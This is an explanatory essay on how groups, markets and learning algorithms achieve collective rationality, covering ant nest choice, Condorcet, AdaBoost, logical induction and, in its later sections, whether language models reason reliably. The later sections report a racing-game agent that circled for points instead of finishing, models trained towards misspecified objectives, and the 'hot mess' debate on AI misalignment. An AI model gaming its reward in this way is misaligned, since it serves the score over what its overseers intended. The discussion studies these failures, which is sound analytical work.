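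Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, measured the response thresholds of real ants. They offered 56 workers from each of six colonies of *Myrmica kotokui* a 3.5% and a 4.0% sugar solution on three occasions. Of the 336 workers, 307 responded the same way each time: 104 drank both solutions, 119 drank only the stronger one, and 84 drank neither. If all 307 tasted both, the weaker solution would get 104 acceptances and the stronger one 223. The difference comes entirely from the 119 ants that drank only the stronger solution, because the others accepted both or refused both.

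When the researchers put both solutions in each colony's foraging area, more ants drank the stronger solution than the weaker one in all six colonies. If each solution were equally likely to attract more drinkers, the stronger one would do so in all six colonies only once in 64 times. As predicted, only the middle group responded differently to the two solutions, but this was almost inevitable because Yamamoto and Hasegawa had defined that group as the ants that accepted one and refused the other. It was less certain that the colony totals would favour the better food when ants visited freely. If eight of ten visitors accept the worse food and seven of eight accept the better one, more ants drink the worse food even though a smaller share of its visitors accept it.

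This procedure relies on differences between components. The exact thresholds for noisy formulas assumed that all gates were equally unreliable, but a colony whose members all had the same acceptance threshold could not distinguish between two nests that both exceeded it. Hasegawa, Mizumoto and colleagues (2017), in *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units*, showed this in simulations and then added a decoy that was a worse version of option A. The group chose A 4,686 times and B 4,702 times without the decoy, and A 4,135 times and B 4,069 times with it, so the balance barely changed. Single units that looked at every option and picked at random among the acceptable ones went from an even split to 11,179 choices of A and 12,974 of B. The decoy therefore took choices away from A, whereas real ants that meet such a decoy come to prefer A. The simulation shows how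 a group can resist decoys, but it does not explain why they sway a lone ant.

Lone ants probably fall for decoys because they compare options with each other. Sasaki and colleagues tested this in 2018 by timing lone ants and colonies as they chose nests. If a chooser weighs two options against each other, having both should take longer than having one. If each option instead races to gather enough support, having two should be quicker, just as the lower of two dice averages about 2.5 while a single die averages 3.5. With two nests instead of one, lone ants took longer and colonies took less time, though the statistical support was modest in both cases (p = 0.04). Colonies also settled on a poor nest faster when a good one was available than when the poor nest was the only option. A race would produce this result because a poor nest can beat a good one only when it gathers support unusually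 fast. *Assessing the rationality of time investment when rock ants choose* (Yirka, 2019) describes a related experiment in which lone ants spent longer choosing between two similar nests than between two very different ones, even though less was at stake. Colonies were equally quick in both cases.

So an ant seems able to compare nests but seldom needs to when other scouts share the work. Pratt thinks colonies are consistent because each ant typically knows only one option and so cannot make a misleading comparison. This limits what the experiments prove, because the colony put its members in a situation where the bias did not arise rather than correcting a bias they were showing at the time. Sasaki and colleagues also acknowledge that workers rarely choose alone in nature and did not evolve to do so.

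### When members influence one another

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, explained in 1785 why counting judgments can work so well. Suppose an odd number n of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

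where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if p is above 1/2, P rises with n and approaches 1. With p = 0.6, a majority of 11 voters is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. If p is below 1/2, the theorem works in reverse: with p = 0.4, the majority of 101 is right only 2% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for majority gates, and so is the need for independent errors.

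If ants voted this way, a colony should easily outdo a single ant. Takao Sasaki, Pratt and others tested this by giving *Temnothorax rugatulus* ants a choice between a dark nest and one whose brightness the researchers could adjust. When the nests were nearly equal in brightness, colonies chose the darker one more often than lone ants did. But Yong (2013) reports in *Madness of Crowds* that in the easiest tasks, lone ants were right 90% of the time and colonies only 80%. A majority of just five independent voters, each right 90% of the time, would be right 99% of the time.

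Colonies fall short of this figure for two reasons. A lone ant visits both nests and sees an obvious difference, while a scout in a colony may visit only one nest, so she judges less well. And the scouts don't act independently, because each recruit goes where another ant leads her. If several ants happen to find the bright nest early, they may reach a quorum there before anyone has gathered support for the dark one.

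This recruitment is a form of positive feedback, in which support for an option attracts more support. It helps colonies make hard choices by amplifying small differences. If recruitment multiplies the ants at one nest by 1.1 and those at another by 0.9 in each round, a tie becomes a lead of about 2.7 to 1 after five rounds. According to the researchers' abstract, reprinted in Yirka (2013), *Field study shows group decision making not always the best*, this process sharpens fine distinctions but can also lock a colony into the worse option.

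Feedback can make a group inconsistent too. In *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) studied a general model in which commitment to an option fades over time but also attracts new commitment, and doubling the commitment more than doubles the attraction. For example, if attraction grows with the square of the number already committed, and one option has 60 supporters while the other has 40, the first attracts 69% of newcomers, because 60² is 3,600 and 40² is 1,600.

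When recruitment in the model is weak, the group hardly discriminates. With one good option and two slightly worse ones, 36% of the group ends up at the good one and 32% at each of the others. Stronger recruitment can bring 96% to the good option, but beyond a certain strength the group can also settle on a worse option that happened to take an early lead. The group decides best near the strength at which this first becomes possible. That strength rises with the number of options, so no single strength is ideal for both two options and four. Adding or removing an option can therefore change how often the group picks the best one, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

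Nicolis and colleagues use this to explain why experiments on different organisms disagree. The slime mould *Physarum*, a single cell that spreads towards food through a network of tubes, changes its preferences when researchers add options. Its feedback is strong because tubes that carry more flow grow thicker. *Temnothorax* ants recruit one nestmate at a time, which is weak feedback, and their preferences stay the same. *Trail Pheromone Does Not Modulate Subjective Reward Evaluation in Lasius niger Ants* extends the idea by predicting that Argentine ants, which conform more to one another's judgments, should make more irrational collective choices than *Lasius niger*, and *Lasius niger* more than *Temnothorax*.

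Context can affect even *Temnothorax* colonies. In *Does the history of option quality affect nest site choice*, Tyler, Vassie and Sasaki (2024) made one nest darker and another brighter over several days, then made the two identical before the colonies had to move. In one version, where both nests had the same average brightness over the period, colonies chose the improving (darkening) nest significantly more often. They may have responded to the trend or remembered which nest was darker the day before. Either way, their choice was not clearly a mistake, since a nest that has been getting worse may be falling apart.

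### Markets with random traders

Economists have made a similar case for markets. According to the law of demand, people buy less of something when its price rises. Textbooks usually derive this by assuming that shoppers choose what they like best, but in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), Gary Becker showed that a limited budget produces much the same result even if shoppers choose at random.

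Suppose each of many shoppers has $12 to spend on coffee and tea, which both cost $2 a cup. Each spends it all, dividing it at random between the two drinks, with all divisions equally likely. On average, they spend $6 on each drink, which buys three cups of each. If coffee rises to $3, the average shopper still spends $6 on it but gets only two cups.

The higher price also makes the shoppers poorer, which could by itself explain why they buy less coffee. To remove that effect, we can give each shopper $15 to spend, just enough to buy the old average basket of three coffees and three teas at the new prices. They now spend an average of $7.50 on each drink, which buys 2.5 cups of coffee and 3.75 of tea. They have moved from coffee to tea, as rational shoppers would, because the new price has changed the range of baskets they can afford. This shift doesn't show that they get what they want,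 since a shopper who hates tea buys as much of it on average as anyone else. But an economist who saw only the totals might conclude that the shoppers had sensible preferences.

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, made a stronger claim, about how efficient a market is. They simulated a double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade occurs whenever a bid and an asking price meet. Each buyer had a value for the item, and each seller had a cost. If a buyer who values an item at $10 buys it from a seller whose cost is $3, their combined gain is $7, whatever the price. Efficiency is the total gain from all trades as a share of the largest total possible.

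Gode and Sunder's traders were programs that named random prices, except that buyers could not bid above their value and sellers could not ask for less than their cost. Efficiency came close to 100%. The restriction rules out trades that would lose money overall and favours the most valuable trades. A buyer with a value of $10 and a seller with a cost of $3 can agree on any price in a $7 range, whereas the same buyer and a seller with a cost of $9 have a range of only $1, so random prices are much more likely to lead to a trade between the first pair. Gode and Sunder called the restriction a budget constraint and credited the efficiency to the structure of the market, which they said could generate collective rationality from individual irrationality.

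In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat (2021) dispute this description. A real budget constraint stops buyers from bidding more money than they have, but someone with $50 can still pay $20 for an item worth $10 to them. To enforce Gode and Sunder's rule, market organisers would have to find out what each item was worth to each buyer and confiscate any extra cash. The rule is better understood as a fact about the traders, who never accept a deal that leaves them worse off. Economists call this individual rationality, and when Gode and Sunder removed it, the market was no longer efficient.

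Gjerstad and Shachat also reject the claim that prices in these markets converge. The typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the random traders, 1.70 for human traders, and 1.74 for simulated traders that learned from past bids.

The criticism refutes the claim that the market needs nothing from its members. It leaves a weaker result that is still surprising, because refusing to trade at a loss takes far less intelligence than finding the best price. Gjerstad and Shachat overstate their case when they conclude that individual rationality is necessary for efficiency. The simulations show that unrestricted random traders fail, but a different restriction might also have worked.

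### Consistent voters and an inconsistent majority

A group procedure can also produce inconsistent choices when every member of the group is consistent. Condorcet discovered this as well. Suppose three voters rank three options as follows.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each ranking is consistent. But voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority's preferences run in a circle, like those of the person in the money pump. Whoever sets the order of voting can therefore choose the winner. If the group votes on A against B and then on the winner against C, C wins, but if it starts with B against C, A wins.

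Such cycles need not be common. If the three voters ranked the options at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations would produce one. However, a better voting rule can't remove the difficulty altogether. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while also meeting three conditions. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options using only the voters' rankings of those two (the independence of irrelevant alternatives), and give no single voter the power to dictate the result.

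The jury theorem does not contradict this, because it concerns two options and voters who are all trying to find the same correct answer. Ants choosing a nest also share a goal, and their threshold rule avoids cycles even with many options. Each nest gets a number of acceptances, so if A has more than B and B has more than C, then A has more than C. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to procedures that use only rankings, and an acceptance also carries information about whether an option is good enough. But the method works only if members keep the same standard regardless of which other options are available. If voters accept A only after seeing something worse, adding a worse option as a decoy can change A's count.

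## Third view: learning can turn weak predictors into a good one

Von Neumann's designer has to know in advance what the machine should compute. On the third view, feedback takes the place of that knowledge. A learning procedure can start with predictors that are barely better than guessing, or with a pool of predictors of unknown quality, and use feedback on their answers to select and weight them until the combined predictor is good. For example, nobody has to define spam as long as somebody can label particular emails as spam or not.

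In the textbook *Machine Learning*, Seldin (2026) describes all learning as selection among candidates and warns that selection can reward luck. Suppose 1,000 poor archers, who each hit the bullseye 1% of the time, and one good archer, who hits it half the time, all take one shot. About ten of the poor archers will hit, so a coach who picks at random from those who hit will probably pick a poor archer. More shots per archer would solve this, and much of learning theory is about how many shots are enough.

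### Boosting

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a procedure that does slightly better than chance can always be turned into one that is almost never wrong. Robert Schapire proved that it can, and he and Yoav Freund later introduced AdaBoost, the best-known method for doing this. *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (Høgsgaard, 2026) defines a weak learner as a procedure that takes labelled examples with weights that add up to 1 and returns a rule whose errors carry at most 1/2 − g of the weight. It must do this for every possible set of weights. The number g is called the learner's edge. If g is 0.1, the rule's errors may carry up to 40% of the weight.

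AdaBoost then works as follows.

1. Give each of the n examples a weight of 1/n.
2. Run the weak learner on the weighted examples to get a rule, and let e be the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.
3. Give the rule a vote of size a = 1/2 × ln((1 − e)/e), so that more accurate rules have larger votes.
4. Multiply the weight of each example the rule got wrong by exp(a) and the weight of each example it got right by exp(−a). Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
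5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds. The final answer is the one with the larger total vote.

Suppose the first rule for detecting spam gets three of ten emails wrong. Its error is 0.3 and its vote counts for 0.42. After rescaling, the three emails it got wrong weigh 1/6 each and the other seven weigh 1/14 each, so its mistakes carry half the total weight. On the new weights the rule is no better than a coin toss, so the weak learner has to return a different one. A majority gate has to be given inputs with independent errors, whereas AdaBoost uses reweighting to find rules that make different mistakes.

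The same arithmetic shows how fast the errors disappear. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the total weight by 2√(e(1 − e)), which is 0.917 in the example. If e is at most 1/2 − g, this factor is at most √(1 − 4g²), which is less than exp(−2g²). Now leave out the rescaling altogether. Any example that the final vote gets wrong must have ended with at least its starting weight, because the votes against the right answer at least matched those for it. The share of examples the final vote gets wrong therefore can't exceed the total weight that remains, which gives

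training error ≤ exp(−2g²T).

With g = 0.1, the bound is exp(−0.02T), which falls below 1% after 231 rounds and below 1/1,000 after 346. If there are 1,000 examples, the vote must then get all of them right, because a single mistake would make the error 1/1,000. Halving the edge to 0.05 means it takes about four times as many rounds, 922, to bring the bound below 1%.

This argument doesn't require independent errors, but it does require the weak learner to have an edge on every set of weights, which is a stronger condition than "slightly better than guessing" suggests. A theorem about games that von Neumann proved in 1928 implies that a weak learner can meet this condition only if some weighted vote of the available rules gets every training example right, with at least 1/2 + g of the vote on the correct side. AdaBoost can find such a vote only if one exists. If every available rule ignores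 how rare Blue cabs are, AdaBoost will keep raising the weight of the cab problem until no rule has an edge, and the guarantee will no longer apply.

The bound also covers only the examples used in training. For new examples from the same source, Høgsgaard proved that AdaBoost's error is at most of the order of

d × ln(ng²/d) / (ng²) + ln(1/δ)/n,

where d measures how rich the pool of rules is and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. A richer pool needs more data for the same reason that a larger crowd of poor archers needs more shots. Earlier work had shown that AdaBoost can do this badly, so the formula is exact up to a constant factor. Since n appears in the first term only alongside g², a learner with half the edge needs four times as many examples to keep that term the same. *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning* (2022) presents a different algorithm that needs somewhat less data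 than AdaBoost, and proves that no method can do substantially better.

*Advances in Boosting (Invited Talk)* (2013) describes bounds on the error for new examples. These bounds depend on the margins, meaning how far the vote on each training example is from a tie, and not on the number of rounds. Further rounds tend to widen the margins, so hundreds of extra rules won't necessarily fit the accidents of the training data.

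### Learning from expert advice

Boosting assumes a fixed source of examples, but another method does not. Each day a forecaster follows one of N experts, then learns how badly each expert did, measured as a loss between 0 and 1. The losses may follow any pattern, even one an opponent chose in advance to make the forecaster do as badly as possible. The forecaster's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best expert in hindsight.

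The method, called multiplicative weights or Hedge, starts every expert with a weight of 1. Each day the forecaster picks an expert with probability proportional to its weight, then multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η is a small number called the learning rate. AdaBoost similarly reweights training examples, but it raises the weight of those the rules get wrong.

The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at N. Write L for the forecaster's expected total loss over T days and L* for the best expert's. The total weight at the end is at least the best expert's own weight, exp(−ηL*). It is also at most N × exp(−ηL + η²T/8), because the total shrinks quickly on days when the forecaster expects to do badly. Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives

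L − L* ≤ ln(N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln(N)/T), and the expected regret is then at most √(T ln(N)/2).

With 100 experts and 10,000 days, η is about 0.06, so a completely wrong forecast reduces an expert's weight by about 6%. The regret is at most 152. If the best expert is wrong on 1,000 days, the forecaster's expected number of mistakes is at most 1,152, even though it starts with no information about which experts are reliable. Adding bad experts raises the regret bound slowly, to only 263 with a million experts instead of 100.

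No method can improve on this guarantee in general. Suppose every expert tosses a fair coin each day. Any forecaster will make 5,000 errors on average in 10,000 days, but the luckiest of 100 coin-tossers will make only about 4,875. Seldin explains that this gap approaches √(T ln(N)/2) as N and T grow.

Boosting can produce a vote that is better than any of its rules, but multiplicative weights guarantees only that the forecaster will do almost as well as the best expert. If the best of the 100 experts is wrong on 4,000 days, the forecaster may be wrong on 4,152. If all the experts share a systematic error, the forecaster will share it too, and its regret will still be low because regret is measured against the best of those experts.

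The regret bound also depends on how much the forecaster finds out. A doctor who chooses among 100 treatments sees the result of the treatment given, but not what the other 99 would have done. Seldin describes a version of the method that estimates the missing losses by dividing each observed loss by the probability of having chosen that treatment. Its regret is at most √(2TN ln(N)), or about 3,035 for 10,000 patients, which is 20 times the bound for a forecaster who sees every expert's loss.

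### A market in mathematical claims

Both methods reward accuracy, but a learning method can also reward consistency. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to uncertainty about mathematics. Somebody who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably give a 10% probability that it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that follows from "1 + 1 = 2", so a perfectly coherent reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. It would therefore have to know every consequence of what it believes.

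Garrabrant and colleagues replaced this impossible standard with a market. A share in a mathematical claim pays $1 if the claim is true, and its price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the claim. A separate process gradually publishes proved theorems. The traders are all the strategies that a program can compute in time that grows no faster than some power of the number of days elapsed. Most of these programs trade senselessly, like the random traders in Gode and Sunder's markets.

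A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can buy one share a day and gain 50 cents on each once the proof appears. Traders don't need to understand the claims to profit. If a claim costs 30 cents and its denial costs 50, anyone can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of getting a dollar back.

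The paper proves that a program can produce such prices. Each day the program

- adds another trader to its list, and gives later traders less influence,
- limits each trader's orders so that it can't lose more than a set budget,
- combines the orders of all the traders so far into one, and
- searches for prices at which the combined order can gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true.

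The combined trader's total gains over all days are therefore less than a dollar. If any single trader could make unlimited profits, the combined trader could too, because it includes a fixed fraction of that trader's orders. So no trader can exploit the market.

Suitable prices exist only because traders must change their orders gradually as prices change. For example, if traders could buy the claim "the price of this claim is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it whenever it wasn't, no price would balance their orders. When they have to shift gradually from buying to selling, there is some price at which they do neither.

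If the axioms are consistent and no efficient trader can exploit the market, every price converges, because a trader could otherwise keep profiting by buying low and selling high. In the limit, the prices form a coherent set of probabilities, with 1 for every provable claim and 0 for every refutable one. Assigning those 1s and 0s in the limit is easy, since a program could price every claim at 0 and raise it to 1 when a proof appears. The more striking result is that the market learns to price true claims near $1 long before their proofs arrive, provided that an efficient program can generate the sequence of claims and each is provable, even if only after an enormous calculation. If the digits of π look random to every efficient trader, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

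This is probably the strongest support for the third view, because consistent beliefs emerge from many arbitrary programs. But this happens only if the program that sets the prices works perfectly and the process that publishes theorems never publishes a falsehood.

Garrabrant and colleagues also say that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". The program runs an ever-growing list of traders and finds prices by trying one set after another. No program can calculate how long the prices will take to become accurate. The price of an unprovable claim stays below some level short of $1. If a program could compute a deadline by which every provable claim must have passed any given level, it could tell which claims are provable by waiting until the deadline and checking their prices. Logicians have proved that no program can tell which claims are provable. The theorem therefore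 guarantees that prices eventually become coherent, but puts no useful limit on how incoherent they may be on any particular day.

### When the feedback is wrong

All these methods need accurate feedback. AdaBoost is particularly sensitive to wrong labels because it raises the weight of examples that the current vote gets wrong. If an ordinary email is mislabelled as spam, a good vote will keep disagreeing with the label, and AdaBoost will keep increasing the email's weight.

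*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010) showed how much damage randomly flipped labels can do. The version of its example in *What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) has four data points. Two rules each give every point a score, and the learner chooses how much weight to give each rule. A positive weighted total means "yes", which is the right answer for all four points. The last column shows the results after training on data with one label in ten flipped.

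| Point | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Total after noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| C | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.53 |

Rule 1 alone gets all four points right, and so does the learner when it is trained on correct labels. AdaBoost in effect minimises a penalty of exp(−total) for each point labelled "yes" and exp(total) for each labelled "no". If the learner is instead trained on nine copies of the data with correct labels and one copy with every label flipped, the weights with the smallest overall penalty are about 1.1 for rule 1 and 10.4 for rule 2. With these weights the learner gets B and C wrong, so it is right on half the points, no better than a coin toss.

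The learner would need a large weight on rule 1 to be confident about B, C and D, but a weight of 100 would give A a total of 100 and its flipped copy a penalty of exp(100). The flipped copy therefore keeps the weight small, and rule 2 decides how the other three points are classified. Since rule 2 scores D five times as strongly as B or C, the penalty is lowest when the learner gets D right and the other two wrong.

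Boosting fails here even though nine out of ten labels at every point are correct, and a majority vote among them would recover the right answer. More rounds don't help. Stopping after one round would still give the right answer in this example, but Long and Servedio proved that neither stopping early nor limiting the size of the weights is a general remedy. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) restates their theorem for any rate of flipped labels between 0 and 1/2 and for a large class of penalties, including those of AdaBoost and its relative LogitBoost. AdaBoost can make up for weak rules with an edge of 0.1 in a few hundred rounds, but even a tiny rate of wrong labels can reduce it to chance on some data sets.

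Mansour and colleagues proved that a booster with a convex penalty, whose slope never decreases as an error grows, finds the best possible answer on this data at any noise rate below 1/2 if it builds decision trees instead of a single weighted sum. A tree can treat A separately from B, so confidence about one doesn't force confidence about the other. Mansour and colleagues argue that most later researchers were therefore wrong to blame boosting or convex penalties for the failure under noise. Long and Servedio had themselves noted that some boosters of a different design tolerate noise. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments supporting another remedy, a penalty that stops rising for examples the learner has little hope of getting right.

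Random errors in feedback are dangerous for some methods, but others, such as multiplicative weights, still work well with them. If each loss is either 0 or 1 and a random 10% of the reports are reversed, every expert's average reported loss becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × its true average, so their ranking stays the same. The bound on the true regret rises from 152 to 152/0.8, or 190.

These methods do not correct systematic errors in feedback. Suppose the people grading answers to the cab problem neglect how rare Blue cabs are. They will mark an answer of 80% as right and the correct answer, 41%, as wrong every time. Multiplicative weights will shift towards the experts who answer 80%, boosting will build a vote that answers 80%, and better methods will reach that wrong answer faster.

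### How far the proofs reach neural networks

Long and Servedio point out that AdaBoost and many other boosters perform a kind of gradient descent, the method engineers use to train neural networks. Gradient descent calculates how a slight change in each adjustable number, or parameter, would change the total penalty, then moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the penalty. A booster moves one parameter per round, the vote of a single rule, whereas training a neural network usually moves all the parameters together. Multiplicative weights also subtracts η times each expert's loss from the logarithm of that expert's weight, much as a gradient step subtracts a multiple of the slope from each parameter.

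AdaBoost's guarantees don't extend to neural networks, despite the resemblance. AdaBoost's penalty is convex in the votes, so the search can't get stuck in a dip above the lowest value. A neural network multiplies parameters in one layer by the results of parameters in another, so its penalty isn't convex. Suppose a network with two parameters, u and v, should learn to make their product equal 1. Its penalty is (uv − 1)², and at u = v = 0 the slope is zero in both directions, so gradient descent that starts there stays there with a penalty of 1. Large networks often train well, but the boosting theorem doesn't explain why.

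A neural network's parts also differ from AdaBoost's. Each rule in AdaBoost predicts the same label as the combined classifier, so it has an error rate and an edge over random guessing. A single neuron usually doesn't predict that label, and training changes what it responds to. The theorems do apply if the components are entire networks. An engineer could treat 100 language models as experts and be sure of doing nearly as well as the best of them, or boost a model that had an edge on every reweighting of the examples. The engineer would still need truthful feedback, and the models could still all fail on the same inputs.

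Feedback in language-model training is imperfect in two ways. Pretraining can score every possible token at once, but it scores them against what somebody wrote, which may not be true. Post-training can reward true answers, but it scores only the answers the model produced, just as a doctor sees only the results of the treatment she chose.

The market for mathematical claims resembles ordinary training even less. Its prices become coherent because the program checks them against every efficient way of exploiting a contradiction. Training a language model to predict text or earn high scores involves no such search. It does not penalize contradictions that never affect the model's score, so only experiments can establish how coherently the model updates its beliefs.

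## Fourth view: learned rationality is brittle, and redundancy cannot repair it

On the fourth view, a language model may behave rationally much of the time, but nothing in its construction makes it do so, and adding copies or votes won't change that. Sceptics who hold this view accept the theorems about gates, juries and boosting, but doubt that a system trained on human text meets their conditions.

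### Rationality learned by imitation

OneManyNone made one version of the case in 2023 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, starting from the fact that the first stage of training rewards a model for imitating text rather than for being right. A model trained only in this way corrects itself when a user tells it that it has made a mistake, because corrections usually follow complaints in its training text. But angry denials sometimes follow complaints too, and the model will produce one if something in the conversation makes a denial more likely than a correction.

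The main example in *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which produced angry replies to one user and a declaration of love for a reporter. OneManyNone calls a model's rationality brittle rather than fake, because the model can stop imitating a rational person and start imitating someone else. The model might still plan well after the switch, so it could pursue a senseless aim competently.

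There is some evidence of brittleness in this sense. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Angelika Romanou and others in which rewording prompts without changing their meaning lowered models' accuracy by up to 12%. A person who understood the question would probably not lose that much accuracy.

One of several readers who replied under the post argued that rationality lies in the methods a system has learned for solving problems, not in any particular output. On this account, the first stage of training builds most of the ability, and later training mainly affects when it shows. A broken machine does its job badly but still has most of the capability, since repairing it is much easier than building one from nothing. OneManyNone accepted this as a point about definitions but maintained that, in practice, nobody can count on the machine staying unbroken.

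Another reply was that predicting text can require more than imitation. Suppose a web page states that 4,729 × 86 = 406,694 without showing the working. There are far too many such products to memorise, so a model that predicts them well must have some method of multiplying, and it can't have copied that method from the page. A commenter thought GPT-4 already showed signs of this, since it seemed to solve complicated problems without writing out the steps. OneManyNone answered that models would probably have fewer irrational failures as they improved, but the number might not reach zero before they matched people in general ability. A third commenter was more pessimistic and pointed to models with billions of parameters that couldn't reliably add two three-digit numbers, which about a hundred logic gates can do.

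According to the post's footnotes, later training could change this conclusion. Developers now use reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, to produce "reasoning models", which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. On problems with checkable answers, developers can reward the model for being right.

Hägele and colleagues compared versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with different amounts of training. Accuracy rose with model size in every version, but more steeply in those trained to reason. Only the reasoning versions were allowed to write out their working before answering, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the extra training.

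The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to reconcile with the imitation argument. In May, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model can't have copied the disproof, because nobody had found one. Imitating human text therefore doesn't limit a model to what humans have already worked out.

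The narrower claim about brittleness still stands, however. Mathematicians can check a proof, and one valid proof settles the question even if the model produced a thousand bad ones first. Such a success is evidence of what the model can do at its best. Someone who asks it for advice once and can't check the reply needs to know how often it does worse than that.

### Nothing to correct against

Another sceptical argument would apply even to a model that never malfunctioned. Von Neumann's redundancy protects a function that a designer has specified, whereas a learned system has only its parameters. If those parameters encode a bad policy and the system runs it correctly, there is no fault for redundancy to repair. In Turing's terms, the system makes errors of conclusion without errors of functioning.

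OneManyNone recalls a program that learned to play a racing video game. It drove in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race, because circling earned more points. Suppose an engineer ran 100 copies and let the majority steer. Without faults, all of them would circle. If faults sent five copies towards the finish line, the other 95 would outvote them, so redundancy would work as intended but override the only copies driving well.

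Hägele and colleagues express the problem as a sum. A model's bias is

bias = (average behaviour − training objective) + (training objective − intended objective).

Suppose a company trains a model to estimate delivery times by rewarding estimates that customers rate highly. A parcel will take 10 days to arrive, but customers give the highest rating to an estimate of 7. The model hasn't fully learned this and answers 8 on average, so its bias is (8 − 7) + (7 − 10) = −2. The first term is the error from incomplete learning, and the second is the gap between the rewarded answer and the true one. With more training, the model will answer 7 every time and its bias will grow to −3. Averaging a thousand estimates wouldn't remove the bias in either case. Hägele and colleagues worry that as models become more capable, errors of the second kind will dominate because the others will shrink towards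 zero.

The obvious reply is that the standard can come from outside the model, as it does in boosting, where feedback supplies it. A chess game has a winner, a proof checker accepts or rejects each step, and a program passes or fails a test. Checks like these can expose an error that every copy makes, which a vote can't do. A checker can also find the one correct proof among a thousand attempts, which a majority vote would discard. Redundancy can therefore help a learned system, because many attempts combined with an independent check can correct a bad policy, at least on tasks where such a check is available.

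But the check has to match what people want. The racing game's points were an automatic, perfectly reliable check, and they caused the trouble. Software tests cover only the cases their writers thought of. Some questions have no agreed check. Hägele and colleagues asked models questions about AI safety, including how they would respond to being disconnected, and in one version removed the multiple-choice options. They could still measure how much a model's answers varied between tries, but they had no target from which to measure bias. A majority vote would make such answers more repeatable but would not show whether the majority was right.

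### The hot mess survey

According to the argument about missing specifications, a model's most serious errors are systematic. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then a researcher at Google Brain, suggested the opposite, that intelligent systems tend to fail erratically. He was responding to the fear that a very intelligent AI would pursue a badly chosen goal without limit, such as covering the Earth in factories to make paperclips. This fear rests on the assumption that an AI will become more coherent as it becomes more intelligent. Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess theory" is that more intelligent agents generally behave less coherently. People are the most intelligent animals known, yet they pursue conflicting goals, change their minds and undermine their own plans.

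To test it, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning, one of whom took two roles. Four people listed 60 entities, made up of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence. Nobody did both rankings or knew the hypothesis, and each ranker started from a different random order.

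One set of raters judged the intelligence of living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models, and another set judged their coherence. Within each of the three groups, the entities judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent. Raters also judged the machine-learning models far less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because the question combined several ideas. It asked how well an entity's behaviour could be explained as the pursuit of a single fixed goal, how consistent its goals were with one another, and how far it avoided undermining itself. A simple creature can do well on the first just because it does very little. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone, but that people understand fewer of the crow's actions.

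The choice of entities may also have created part of the pattern. An organisation can become well known by being clever or by sticking to its purpose, and one that does neither is unlikely to be listed. Among listed organisations, the less clever ones will therefore tend to be more single-minded, even if the two qualities are unrelated in organisations generally. This can't explain the result for animals, which don't become well known in that way. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and described its results as suggestive, not definitive.

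Even if the pattern is real, intelligent systems aren't necessarily safe. Sohl-Dickstein noted that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability rises tenfold while that fraction falls from 80% to 40%, the agent becomes five times as effective. As one reader reconstructed it, the argument in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the post that reported the survey, would imply that more powerful agents can't harm weaker ones. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, considered the arguments reasonable but too weak to support the conclusion. Humans are much less coherent than sea anemones but can still harm them.

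### Splitting a model's errors in two

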